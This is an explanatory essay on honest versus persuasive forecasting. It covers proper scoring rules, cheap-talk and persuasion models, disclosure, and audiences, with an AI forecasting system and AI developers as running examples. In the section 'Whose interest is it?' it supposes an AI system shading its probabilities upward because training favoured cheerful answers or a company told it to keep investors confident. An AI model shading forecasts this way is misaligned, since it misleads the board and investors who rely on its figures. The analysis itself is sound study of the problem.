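# Forecasts that inform and forecasts that persuade in AI communication

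## What is the difference between a forecast that informs and one that persuades?

A forecast is a statement about an uncertain future event, and people mostly ask for one to help them make a decision. Weather services forecast rain, companies forecast their profits, and the developers of artificial intelligence forecast what their next models will be able to do and when. AI systems also produce forecasts, often as probabilities, for businesses to use in planning. Investors, regulators, customers and the public often hear forecasts too, and a forecaster may care a good deal about what these audiences believe. Statisticians have worked out how to reward a forecaster for accuracy, and economists have studied how much to believe a speaker who has something to gain. Both bodies of work are relevant when the same forecast is meant to inform and to persuade.

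Suppose a company plans to launch a product by the end of 2027. Its board must decide whether to lease a larger warehouse, so it asks an AI system for the chance that the launch happens on time. The system estimates 0.30 from past projects, the current backlog and the past performance of the company's suppliers. The board is the decision-maker, and it wants an accurate figure because it will act on it. The company also prints the figure in a letter to investors. They are an outside audience, meaning anyone else who hears the forecast and whose beliefs the forecaster may want to change. The company could probably raise money more cheaply if investors read 0.40.

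### One sentence, four readings

The letter might give no probability, only the sentence "We expect the launch by 2027." As a forecast, that sentence means the company thinks it will launch by then. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a business forecasting textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available. It defines goals as what you would like to happen, and adds that businesses often confuse the two. A company can sincerely have the goal of launching by 2027 even if it has only a 30 per cent chance of doing so.

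A promise goes further, because it commits the speaker to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a promise expresses an intention, while an assertion expresses a belief, and speakers can promise only future things that are under their own control. A launch that depends on a supplier is therefore awkward to promise. A warning is a forecast that the speaker gives so that the hearer can take precautions. Customers who rely on the company's old product might read the sentence as a warning if the launch means the end of support for that product. A warning can be worth giving even when the harm is unlikely, and if it works, it may prevent the harm.

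The same sentence can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future." It also retells a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists match. But if the cart and a list disagree, the husband has to correct the cart, while the detective has to correct the list. A forecast is like the detective's list, so if a product launch looks late, the forecaster should change the forecast. A goal or promise is like the husband's list, so the company should change the launch to meet the date. A company can profit from the ambiguity. Investors may put in money because they heard a forecast, and after the date has passed the company can say it had only stated an aim.

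### Persuading with accurate numbers

The company can mislead investors without giving a false number. If the system estimates a 0.70 chance of a limited release to a hundred customers and a 0.30 chance of general sale, a letter that says "launch: 70 per cent" reports only the easier event. The company could also choose a later date, since the chance of general sale by the middle of 2028 might be 0.80. It could use vague wording, such as "could well launch in 2027", which fits almost any probability. It could give a range of "20 to 60 per cent", which includes the 0.30 estimate but suggests the midpoint, 0.40. If the estimate was 0.45 in March and 0.30 in June, the company could publish the first and not the second. Forecasters guard against some of this with resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. These criteria specify the event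 and the date, but they don't require the company to publish the June update.

A sincere forecast can also persuade. Had the honest estimate been 0.80, investors might have bought shares on the strength of it, to the company's delight, and nobody would have misled anybody. So an effect on the audience cannot be what separates the two kinds of forecast. A better test is to ask whether the forecaster would have said the same thing, in the same words and at the same time, if the audience's reaction had been worth nothing to it. Where the answer is no, persuasion has shaped the forecast. Shading is the narrower case of stating a forecast that differs from one's real belief in order to influence someone. (For an AI system, "belief" here means the probability it would give if only accuracy counted.)

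Shading is easy to confuse with honest error. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished whether a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment, whether it matches what then happens, and whether it helps anyone decide. A sincere forecast of 0.30 can be poor because the system overlooked a supplier's bankruptcy, and a shaded forecast of 0.40 can be accurate by luck. Comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals forecast bias, the average difference between the two, but gives little evidence of whether the forecaster intended it.

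### Calibration and the Brier score

The board cannot tell from one launch whether 0.30 was right, but over many launches it can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About three in ten of the launches given a probability of 0.30 should happen on time.

A calibrated forecast can still be used to persuade. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives an example in which each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8. The truthful forecast is an 80 per cent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. A forecaster who announces only 60 and 40 per cent is also calibrated, provided it rains on 60 per cent of the days given the higher figure and 40 per cent of the days given the lower. A forecaster can use this freedom to influence decisions. Suppose an AI system forecasts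 whether a hundred launches will happen on time, where fifty have a true chance of 0.80 and fifty have 0.20, and investors fund any launch forecast at 0.60 or above. Truthful forecasts get fifty launches funded. If the system instead announces 0.60 for all fifty strong launches and twenty-five of the weak ones, and 0.20 for the rest, then forty of the strong launches and five of the weak ones in the 0.60 group will happen on time, which is 60 per cent of the group. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but investors fund seventy-five launches instead of fifty.

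The Brier score does penalise this. Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason for what he called "hedging" or "playing the system", and he proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out the modern form for yes-or-no events. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and that number. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and saying 0.50 every time gives 0.25. Brier's own version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. In the example of the hundred launches, blurring worsens the expected score from 0.16 to 0.22 on the modern scale.

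Why is honesty best under this score? Write p for the forecaster's real belief and q for the probability it states. With chance p the launch happens on time and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the launch itself. The other term is zero when q = p and positive everywhere else, so any misstatement makes the expected score worse. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The Brier score is one of many such rules. Of the two big public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic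 score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

### What influence adds

All of this assumes that the forecaster wants only a good score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its toy example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. Because the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, an ordinary scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest answer.

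The launch case shows how large the distortion gets. Give the forecaster, on top of its score, an influence payoff of k times the stated probability, where k measures what investors' optimism is worth to it in Brier points. It now wants to make

kq − (q − p)²

as large as possible. Raising q by a little brings in k per unit and costs 2(q − p) per unit, and the two balance at

q = p + k/2,

with 1 as the ceiling. If p = 0.30 and k = 0.20, the best report is 0.40. The expected Brier score goes from 0.21 to 0.22, a loss of 0.01, and the influence gained is worth 0.02.

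Shading a forecast slightly carries such a small penalty because the penalty is the square of the exaggeration. The first percentage point of exaggeration brings a penalty of 0.0001 and a gain of 0.002 from influence. Other smooth scoring rules use different formulas but have the same weakness, because the penalty barely rises near the honest report, while the gain from influence starts with the first point.

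A loss of 0.01 per question matters over many forecasts, but a board with a single launch won't notice it. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites scores from one forecasting benchmark of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record) and about 0.121 for the general public, so a forecaster who lost 0.01 on every question would lose two fifths of that gap. On a single launch, the shaded forecast scores better than the honest one three times in ten, when the launch happens on time. To establish that launches forecast at 0.40 happen on time at a rate of 0.30, the board would need nearly a hundred of them for the difference to reach two standard errors.

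The formula also assumes that someone will check the forecast. If the chance of a check is s, the best report becomes p + k/(2s), so at s = 0.5 the shading doubles and the stated forecast rises to 0.50. At s = 0 the accuracy term disappears and the forecast becomes cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, cannot be verified when sent and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that even such a message can inform when the speaker's interests overlap enough with the listener's.

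Forecasts made around the 2016 Brexit referendum look a lot like this. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) compares financial institutions, which stood to lose if Britain left the European Union, with other forecasters of British growth. The financial institutions overstated the short-term damage from leaving by 0.73 percentage points more than the others did. Those that newspapers had mentioned more often, and that therefore had more influence, overstated it by a further 0.4 points. The two groups did not differ in their forecasts of growth if Britain stayed, which was the more likely outcome and so the one where lying was riskier. The evidence is indirect. Individual forecasts for a Leave vote were mostly unavailable from before the referendum, so the researchers used ones from a few days after it, and nobody can observe what a bank really believes. The bankers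 may have been sincerely pessimistic, but that does not easily explain the link with newspaper coverage, and the researchers found no similar gap at the start of the 2008 financial crisis.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same whatever the forecaster says. This assumption fails for a performative forecast, which is one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* mentions the Federal Reserve, whose statement that economic indicators are positive can help to make them positive. If a published forecast of 0.40 brings in money that pays for engineers, the chance of launching on time may rise above the original estimate of 0.30, which is then out of date.

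### What the audience can undo

Investors who know that k = 0.20 can subtract 0.10 from the stated forecast, so they read 0.40 as 0.30 and the company gains nothing by exaggerating. The company still has to exaggerate, because investors would read a truthful 0.30 as 0.20. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) defines lying as departing from the literal meaning of the words, and deceiving as causing a false belief. By these definitions, a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational listener, but a literally true statement can deceive a listener who expects exaggeration and corrects for it. When the paper's model penalises only lying, the speaker reports the literally correct message plus a constant, which is the form of q = p + k/2. Investors cannot fully correct for the bias near the top of the scale. With k = 0.20, the company states 1.00 for every belief from 0.90 upwards, so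 investors cannot tell 0.91 from 0.99.

The board can also restore honesty by adjusting the forecaster's reward. Boutilier shows that a decision-maker who knows the expert's stake can do this by deducting the stake from the reward. In the launch case, the board would deduct k times the stated forecast. If the board's estimate of k is too low by 0.10, the forecaster will still shade its forecast by 0.05.

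Investors who don't know k are worse off. Suppose they think k is either 0 or 0.40, with equal odds. A stated 0.40 then comes either from an honest forecaster who believes 0.40 or from a shading one who believes 0.20. If nothing else favours either reading, their best guess is 0.30, which is wrong by 0.10 in both cases. The errors cancel over many companies, so investors are not fooled on average, but they learn less from each figure. They also discount an honest company's forecast because other companies may shade theirs.

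Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, found this effect in stock markets. New US rules in 2006 made companies disclose more about executives' pay, which showed more clearly what managers stood to gain from good results. Investors then responded more strongly to earnings reports from companies covered by the rules than to reports from companies not yet covered. Earnings reports describe past profits, so the finding supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be for forecasts.

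### Whose interest is it?

For an AI system, k stands for whatever its training or instructions reward besides accuracy. The people who rated its answers during training may have liked cheerful ones, in which case the system may shade its forecasts out of habit, without any plan. Or the company using it may have told it to keep investors confident, in which case the shading serves the company's interest. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems also acquire aims of their own that favour one forecast over another.

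The interest is easier to locate with an AI developer, a company that builds such systems. If the product is the developer's own next model, k represents money, customers and regulation, and the interest belongs to the people who own and run the business. k can also be negative, in which case the best report is lower than the real belief. For example, an executive's claim about a model's abilities may attract an investor but alarm a regulator.

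Investors who read 0.40 in the letter cannot tell whether the system or the finance director raised the forecast, but the difference is large for the board. If the system gave 0.30 and the finance director printed 0.40, the company's files contain both numbers and an auditor can compare them. If the system itself gave 0.40, the board relied on that same figure when it signed its warehouse lease, and the files contain no record of the 0.30.

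## When can a forecaster with an interest in the outcome be believed?

Investors who read the company's letter cannot see its files. If they also can't check the forecast before they invest, and the company faces no penalty for a false one, they may wonder whether to give it any weight. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, answered this question for one forecaster and one audience. The audience can learn roughly where the truth lies, but it learns less as the two sides' interests diverge, and nothing once they are far enough apart.

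### The Crawford-Sobel model

Suppose an investment fund has a million dollars and must decide what share of it, a, to put into the company. The company knows p, its real chance of launching on time. The fund knows only that p lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the fund knew p, it would invest exactly the share p. The company would like it to invest p + b, where b is the preference gap, meaning how far the action the forecaster wants differs from the one the audience would choose if fully informed. (The company doesn't want the whole million whatever happens, because money it can't use would only shrink the founders' stake.) Each side loses the square of its distance from its ideal:

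fund's loss = (a − p)²

company's loss = (a − p − b)²

The company learns p and sends any message it likes, and then the fund picks a. Both sides know b. The message is cheap talk, and the company cannot commit in advance to a way of reporting.

The company can't be expected to report p exactly. Let b be 0.12, and suppose the fund believes whatever figure it reads. A company with p = 0.30 wants an investment of 0.42, so it states 0.42. If the fund subtracted 0.12 from every figure, the company would state 0.54. As Farrell and Rabin point out, the company can add back any discount the fund applies. Under the Brier score, the forecaster stopped at p + k/2, but here there is no penalty to limit exaggeration.

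It is tempting to conclude that the fund should ignore the company. Farrell and Rabin find the flaw in that conclusion, which is the assumption that a message must mean something precise if it means anything. Suppose the fund listens only for whether the company calls its prospects "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. If it hears "low", it knows that p is between 0 and c and invests the average, c/2. If it hears "high", it invests (1 + c)/2. A company exactly on the line must like both investments equally, so its ideal has to fall halfway between them:

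c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.12, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.26, and the fund invests 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". A company with p = 0.20 wants an investment of 0.32. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.31, while saying "low" falls short by 0.19, so it truthfully says "low". It would prefer to exaggerate a little, but "high" is too large an exaggeration. Companies with p = 0.30 and p = 0.95 both say "high".

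So although vague wording can mislead, it can also be the most informative thing a biased forecaster can credibly say. The fund would gain nothing by insisting on a number, because every company above the line would pick an impressive figure and the fund would have to read them all as "high".

### How much gets through

More words are possible when b is smaller. The same argument about companies on a dividing line, applied to each line in turn, shows that every range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total has to equal 1. There is room for the lowest range only if

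2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Within a range of length ℓ, the fund's expected loss is the variance of p, which is ℓ²/12. Averaged over all the ranges, this comes to

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the fund would lose if the N ranges were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because they aren't.

| Preference gap b | Most ranges possible | Dividing lines | Fund's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
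| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.08, the three ranges reduce the fund's loss from 0.083, its loss with no information, to about 0.026. The third word adds very little. It covers only companies with a chance below 0.013, and with two words the loss would be 0.027. At b = 0.25, the "low" range disappears, so every company says "high" and the fund learns nothing.

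The ranges are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. A company that is tempted to exaggerate can be fairly exact about bad prospects but is always vague about good ones. The pattern is reversed for a forecaster that wants a smaller response than the audience would choose, such as a business hoping to avoid regulation.

The company suffers from this too. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that the forecaster's expected loss equals the audience's plus b². At b = 0.12, the company's expected loss is 0.050. It would lose only 0.014 if the fund could rely on it to tell the exact truth, but once the company knows p it has an incentive to exaggerate, and the fund knows this.

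The exact numbers depend on the square losses and the even spread of p, but Crawford and Sobel proved that all communication takes the form of ranges under much broader assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it without changing the theorem. Any two investments the fund might make in response to messages must be at least b apart. At the value of p where the company likes both investments equally, its ideal is p + b, so the higher investment must be at least that high, while the lower one can be at most p. The company therefore can't credibly report p exactly, because that would require investments closer together than b.

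### Babbling

Even when b is small, the fund may learn nothing from the letter. If the fund ignores the letter, the company gains nothing by changing what it writes, and if the letter is unrelated to p, the fund is right to ignore it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone, and every game of cheap talk has a babbling one.

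Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have enough reason to cooperate. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky describes a more formal test, from Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), which an equilibrium fails if a company with the worst possible prospects would rather reveal them if it could. With b = 0.12, a company with p = 0 wants an investment of 0.12. Under babbling it gets 0.50, which is 0.38 too much. If it could prove that p = 0, it would get nothing, which is only 0.12 too little. So it would rather admit its poor prospects, and the fund has reason to believe the admission because the company's bias is upward. With two words, "low" already brings the company 0.13, so it has no wish to say more. When losses are squared and prospects are evenly spread, only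 the equilibrium with the most ranges passes this test.

All this means that the company wants only a limited investment. If it wanted the largest possible investment whatever p is, every company would send any message that raised the investment, and the fund could learn nothing from a forecast about a single launch. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whether or not she can do it.

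A forecaster with an interest in the outcome may still be believable when it makes comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which one suits the buyer better. Telling the truth raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A company with two products in development might likewise be believable when it says which will be ready first, even though investors can't trust the date it gives for either. But if the seller earns even slightly more from one of the goods, it will want to recommend that one.

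A developer's forecast that its next model will be able to do some task by a certain date is close to cheap talk when it is published, because outsiders can't yet verify it and the developer is free to revise it. But outsiders can check the forecast once the date arrives, so a developer that forecasts often has some reason for restraint to protect its reputation. Outsiders also don't know the gap b. A developer trying to raise as much money as possible is probably closer to the job applicant than to a company with a gap of 0.08, so its dates deserve less weight than the table might suggest.

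### Evidence the forecaster can withhold but not falsify

Suppose instead that the company has a test result between 0 and 1 that it can withhold but cannot falsify. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Suppose also that the company wants as much money as possible, which is the case where cheap talk fails completely, and that the fund invests a share equal to the result it expects.

Suppose the fund at first assumes that a silent company has an average result, 0.50. Every company with a result above 0.50 then publishes. The companies that stay silent have results between 0 and 0.50, so the fund should expect 0.25 from them. Every company above 0.25 then publishes, the average of the silent ones drops to 0.125, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in the same year, showed this effect,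 which economists call unravelling. Buyers assume that whatever a seller withholds is unfavourable, so sellers disclose what they know out of self-interest.

Unravelling needs the fund to be sure that the company has a result to publish. Suppose there is only a one in two chance that it ran the test. Silence could now be innocent, and companies with poor results can hide among those with none. The process stops where a company's result equals what the fund expects from a silent company. Writing t for that point,

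t = (½ · ½ + ½ · t²/2) / (½ + ½t),

which gives t = 0.41. Companies with results below 0.41 stay silent, and the fund invests 0.41 in them. Publishing may also be expensive, for instance because it reveals something to competitors. If it costs the company as much as losing 0.10 of investment, results below 0.20 stay hidden even when everyone knows the test took place. And the whole argument assumes an audience that notices what is missing. A fund that forgets to ask about the test will treat a silent company as an average one.

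A benchmark result, meaning a model's score on a standard set of tasks, fits this kind of disclosure if outsiders can run the same tasks on the same model. However, readers may not know which tests the developer ran. If it tried twenty benchmarks and published the best five, readers who don't know about the other fifteen can't treat the missing results as a bad sign. They can infer more from a missing result when every rival reports that benchmark.

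A true score also does little to verify a forecast based on it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a presentation to investors that combines an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by prestigious bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The auditor can check last year's accounts, but the bankers can check only the reasoning behind the forecast, because next year's profits don't exist yet. Similarly, a developer can publish a verifiable score for today's model beside an unverifiable date for the next one, and readers may trust the date more than they should because the score can be checked.

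### Committing to a rule in advance

We can also drop the assumption that the company can't bind itself in advance. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses how to produce information before knowing what it will show, and must then report the result in full. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty.

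Without an investigation, the judge would acquit all of a hundred defendants, and after a perfect one would convict only the 30 who are guilty. But the prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and his only legal obligation is to report the results. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

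The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, and she is still right to convict. But the investigation hasn't helped her, because she is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The calibrated forecaster who blurred the forecasts for a hundred launches to get 75 of them funded did much the same thing. If the prosecutor could choose his report after learning the truth, he would always report guilt, and the judge would go back to acquitting everyone.

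Whether commitment helps the audience depends on how the audience acts. The prosecutor gains from blurring because the judge makes a yes-or-no decision with a threshold, and the result is 30 wrongful convictions. The investment fund adjusts its investment smoothly, and the company's expected loss is the fund's plus b². A company that could commit would therefore reveal p exactly. At b = 0.12, this would reduce the fund's loss from 0.035 to zero and the company's from 0.050 to 0.014.

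The commitment model fits a published reporting policy, such as a developer's pledge to run a named set of tests on every new model and release all the results. The developer has to make the pledge before seeing the results, and something has to stop it from dropping the pledge when the results are bad. The pledge also needs to be read closely, because a developer that chooses the tests is in the prosecutor's position. If a regulator will approve any model that passes, the developer would like a test that passes every safe model and as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate.

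*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a policy that holds only some of the time. The report follows the announced rule with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the interested party wants, and the audience can't tell which has happened. Suppose the prosecutor is in that position and reports guilt whenever he gets to choose. Even if the official investigation never pointed to an innocent defendant, the judge would convict only if the rule held at least four times in seven. Below that, most of the defendants reported as guilty would be innocent, so she would acquit them all. A reporting policy that outsiders think the developer follows half the time may therefore be useless to both the developer and outsiders.

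*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the Crawford-Sobel game and argues that cheap talk describes AI advisors better than commitment does. Such a system answers after it has seen the relevant information, and it can't commit to a reporting policy that outsiders have verified. Training could arguably come close to commitment, because it fixes how a model tends to answer, and anyone could measure that tendency by asking the model many questions with known answers. But this would work only if the company running the model couldn't quietly change its instructions afterwards.

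### What people do in the laboratory

People in experiments tell more of the truth than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One student saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The other then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action was higher than the number by a fixed gap. With a gap of 0.5, the theory predicts complete honesty, because even the smallest possible lie, overstating the number by 2, would push the action higher than the sender wants. With a gap of 4, it predicts messages that reveal nothing about the number.

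| Gap | Number and message: predicted correlation | Number and message: actual correlation | Number and action: predicted correlation | Number and action: actual correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Communication got worse as the gap grew, as Sobel and Crawford predicted. But except at the smallest gap, the messages contained more information than their theory allows. When the gap was 4 and the message was 5, the secret number averaged 3.25, so the message was exaggerated but still informative.

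The listeners gained little from the extra truth. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the secret number less closely than the theory predicts, even though the messages were more truthful than predicted. At a gap of 4 they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5 each time. They believed too much of what they heard, and the senders gained at their expense. Thirty-one rounds of practice made no clear difference. Cai and Wang could explain much of this by supposing that some senders tell the truth and some listeners believe them, while others think a step or two further ahead.

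Having to pick a number makes it hard for a sender to be vague, but this doesn't seem to explain the honesty in the experiment. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compared senders who had to send a number with senders who could write freely. The secret number ran from −100 to 100, and the gap was 40 or 80, which on the fund's scale would be a b of 0.20 or 0.40. The correlation between the secret number and the listener's action was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numeric messages, so free text led to more communication. Most of the gain in earnings again went to the senders. The study had only 74 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

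This honesty has limits. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2017) reports a starker game with 384 people. A ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The listener won two dollars for guessing its colour, and the sender won two dollars if the guess was red, whatever the truth. When senders could say anything and their announced rule decided the message only a fifth of the time, the correlation between ball and guess was 0.09, where theory predicted zero. When they could stay silent but not lie, it was 0.80, where theory predicted 1. Guesses therefore matched the ball much more closely when senders couldn't lie.

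Commitment had much less effect than predicted. When senders were fully bound to a rule but free to choose a misleading one, the correlation was 0.21 rather than the predicted 0.50. A sender's best rule is to say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. On average, senders said "red" for only 74 per cent of the red balls and for 44 per cent of the blue ones. Across all senders, the ball was therefore red for about 46 per cent of "red" messages, slightly too few for a listener to act on them.

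## What changes when the same forecast reaches two audiences?

So far the company's letter has had one reader, an investment fund. In practice, a union may also read the forecast before asking for a pay rise, a competitor may read it before deciding whether to enter the market, and the company's board may have to plan with it. They all want an accurate forecast, but the company may want each of them to believe something different. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when a second audience makes a forecaster more honest, and when it stops a reader from trusting a message they could have trusted in private.

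### The Farrell-Gibbons model

Suppose the company knows whether its launch will be on time or late. Two audiences, Q and R, don't know. Each has to prepare for one or the other, and does best by preparing for what will really happen. Neither cares what the other does. The company's message is cheap talk, and its payoff is the sum of one part that depends on Q and one that depends on R. The part that depends on Q is:

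| | Launch will be on time | Launch will be late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q prepares for an on-time launch | v₁ | 0 |
| Q prepares for a late launch | 0 | v₂ |

The part that depends on R has the same form, with w₁ and w₂ in place of v₁ and v₂. Any of the four numbers can be negative. If v₂ is −10, the company loses 10 when Q correctly prepares for a late launch, so it would like Q to prepare incorrectly in that case.

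In private, Q can believe the company only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, because otherwise the company would sometimes want to lie. The same goes for R, with w₁ and w₂. In public, the company has to tell both audiences the same thing, so an honest message is credible if the totals v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero. A company that could be honest with each audience in private could therefore also be honest in public. The reverse doesn't hold, which leaves five possible cases.

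Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, chose numbers for all five to test the model on students. In the launch example, the first number in each pair below is what the company gains when an audience is right rather than wrong about an on-time launch. The second is the gain for a late launch.

| Case | Q alone | R alone | Both in public | Where the company can be honest |
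| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 35, 35 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 10, 10 | With Q, and in public |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | −5, −5 | With Q only |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 10, 10 | In public only |
| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | −35, −35 | Nowhere |

One-sided discipline and subversion differ only in how much the company gains when Q gets it right. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm whose statements reach both the capital market and a rival that may enter its industry. If the firm spoke only to the rival, it would always try to discourage entry, so the rival would ignore it. Suppose the firm could be honest with the capital market. If raising money matters more to it than keeping the rival out, its public statements are credible and the rival learns from them too. If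 keeping the rival out matters more, investors can no longer trust what the firm says in public. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that letters of recommendation are private for a similar reason, since a writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter.

In mutual discipline, neither audience could believe the company in private. Suppose Q is a union and R is a bond-rating agency. The company wants the union to expect a late launch, so that it asks for less, and the agency to expect an on-time one. If the launch is on time, the company loses 10 with the union by admitting it but gains 20 with the agency. If the launch is late, the company gains 20 with the union by admitting it but loses 10 with the agency. Lying in public would therefore lose the company more with one audience than it gained with the other.

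The company may still prefer to say nothing. Suppose that without any information the union would prepare for a late launch and the agency for an on-time one. They could differ this way even if they start from the same odds, as long as they fear different mistakes. Silence then brings the company 20 whether the launch is late or on time, while an honest public forecast brings only 10. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for a promotion. Both candidates stay with the firm as long as neither knows who will get it. Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to refuse to speak in public, though he may be happy to make meaningless private statements.

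Being believed can't leave a company worse off if both audiences would prepare for the same outcome without a forecast. The company could always forecast that outcome, and both audiences would prepare as if it had said nothing.

### Averaging the preference gaps

When only two truths are possible, an audience learns either everything or nothing. In the Crawford-Sobel model, a message can also be partly informative, and Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) added a second audience to that model in *How to talk to multiple audiences*.

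Suppose the fund faces the same choice as before, but the company's finance director now forecasts p, the chance of an on-time launch, and the board uses her forecast too. The board will choose what share of a warehouse to lease and, like the fund, would choose exactly p if it knew p. The director wants the board to choose p + b₁ and the fund to choose p + b₂, and her loss is the sum of the squared differences between these targets and the actual choices.

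If she speaks to them separately, each conversation goes as if the other audience didn't exist. If she makes one public forecast, both audiences have the same information and so expect the same value of p. Call it m. Both choose m, and her loss is

(m − p − b₁)² + (m − p − b₂)² = 2(m − p − b̄)² + ½(b₁ − b₂)²,

where b̄ is the average of b₁ and b₂. Her message has no effect on the last term, so she wants m to be as close as possible to p + b̄. That is exactly what she would want if she faced a single audience with a gap of b̄. (Goltsman and Pavlov set the model up the other way round, with a forecaster who wants p and audiences who want something else, but the algebra is the same.) All the results for one audience therefore carry over, and a public forecast conveys nothing if the average gap is 0.25 or more in either direction.

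Suppose the director wants the fund to invest 0.3 more than it would choose, and wants a union's wage claim to be 0.3 lower than the union would choose. In private, neither can learn anything from her, because both gaps are larger than 0.25 in size. In public, she can report p exactly, because the gaps of 0.3 and −0.3 average zero. If both audiences believe her, her loss is 0.18 when she reports p honestly and 0.18 + 2Δ² when she misstates it by Δ. She could also report p exactly in public if the gaps were 3 and −3, since only the average matters.

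The director can be completely honest only if the gaps cancel exactly, but her forecast is still useful if they nearly cancel. Gaps of 0.3 and −0.2 average 0.05, so she can report one of three ranges, and each audience's loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it knew nothing. The director may also care more about one audience than the other. Goltsman and Pavlov show that, with squared losses, she then acts on a weighted average of the gaps. If the fund matters twice as much to her as the union, gaps of 0.3 for the fund and −0.3 for the union have a weighted average of 0.10, so she can report one of two ranges, and each audience's loss is 0.031.

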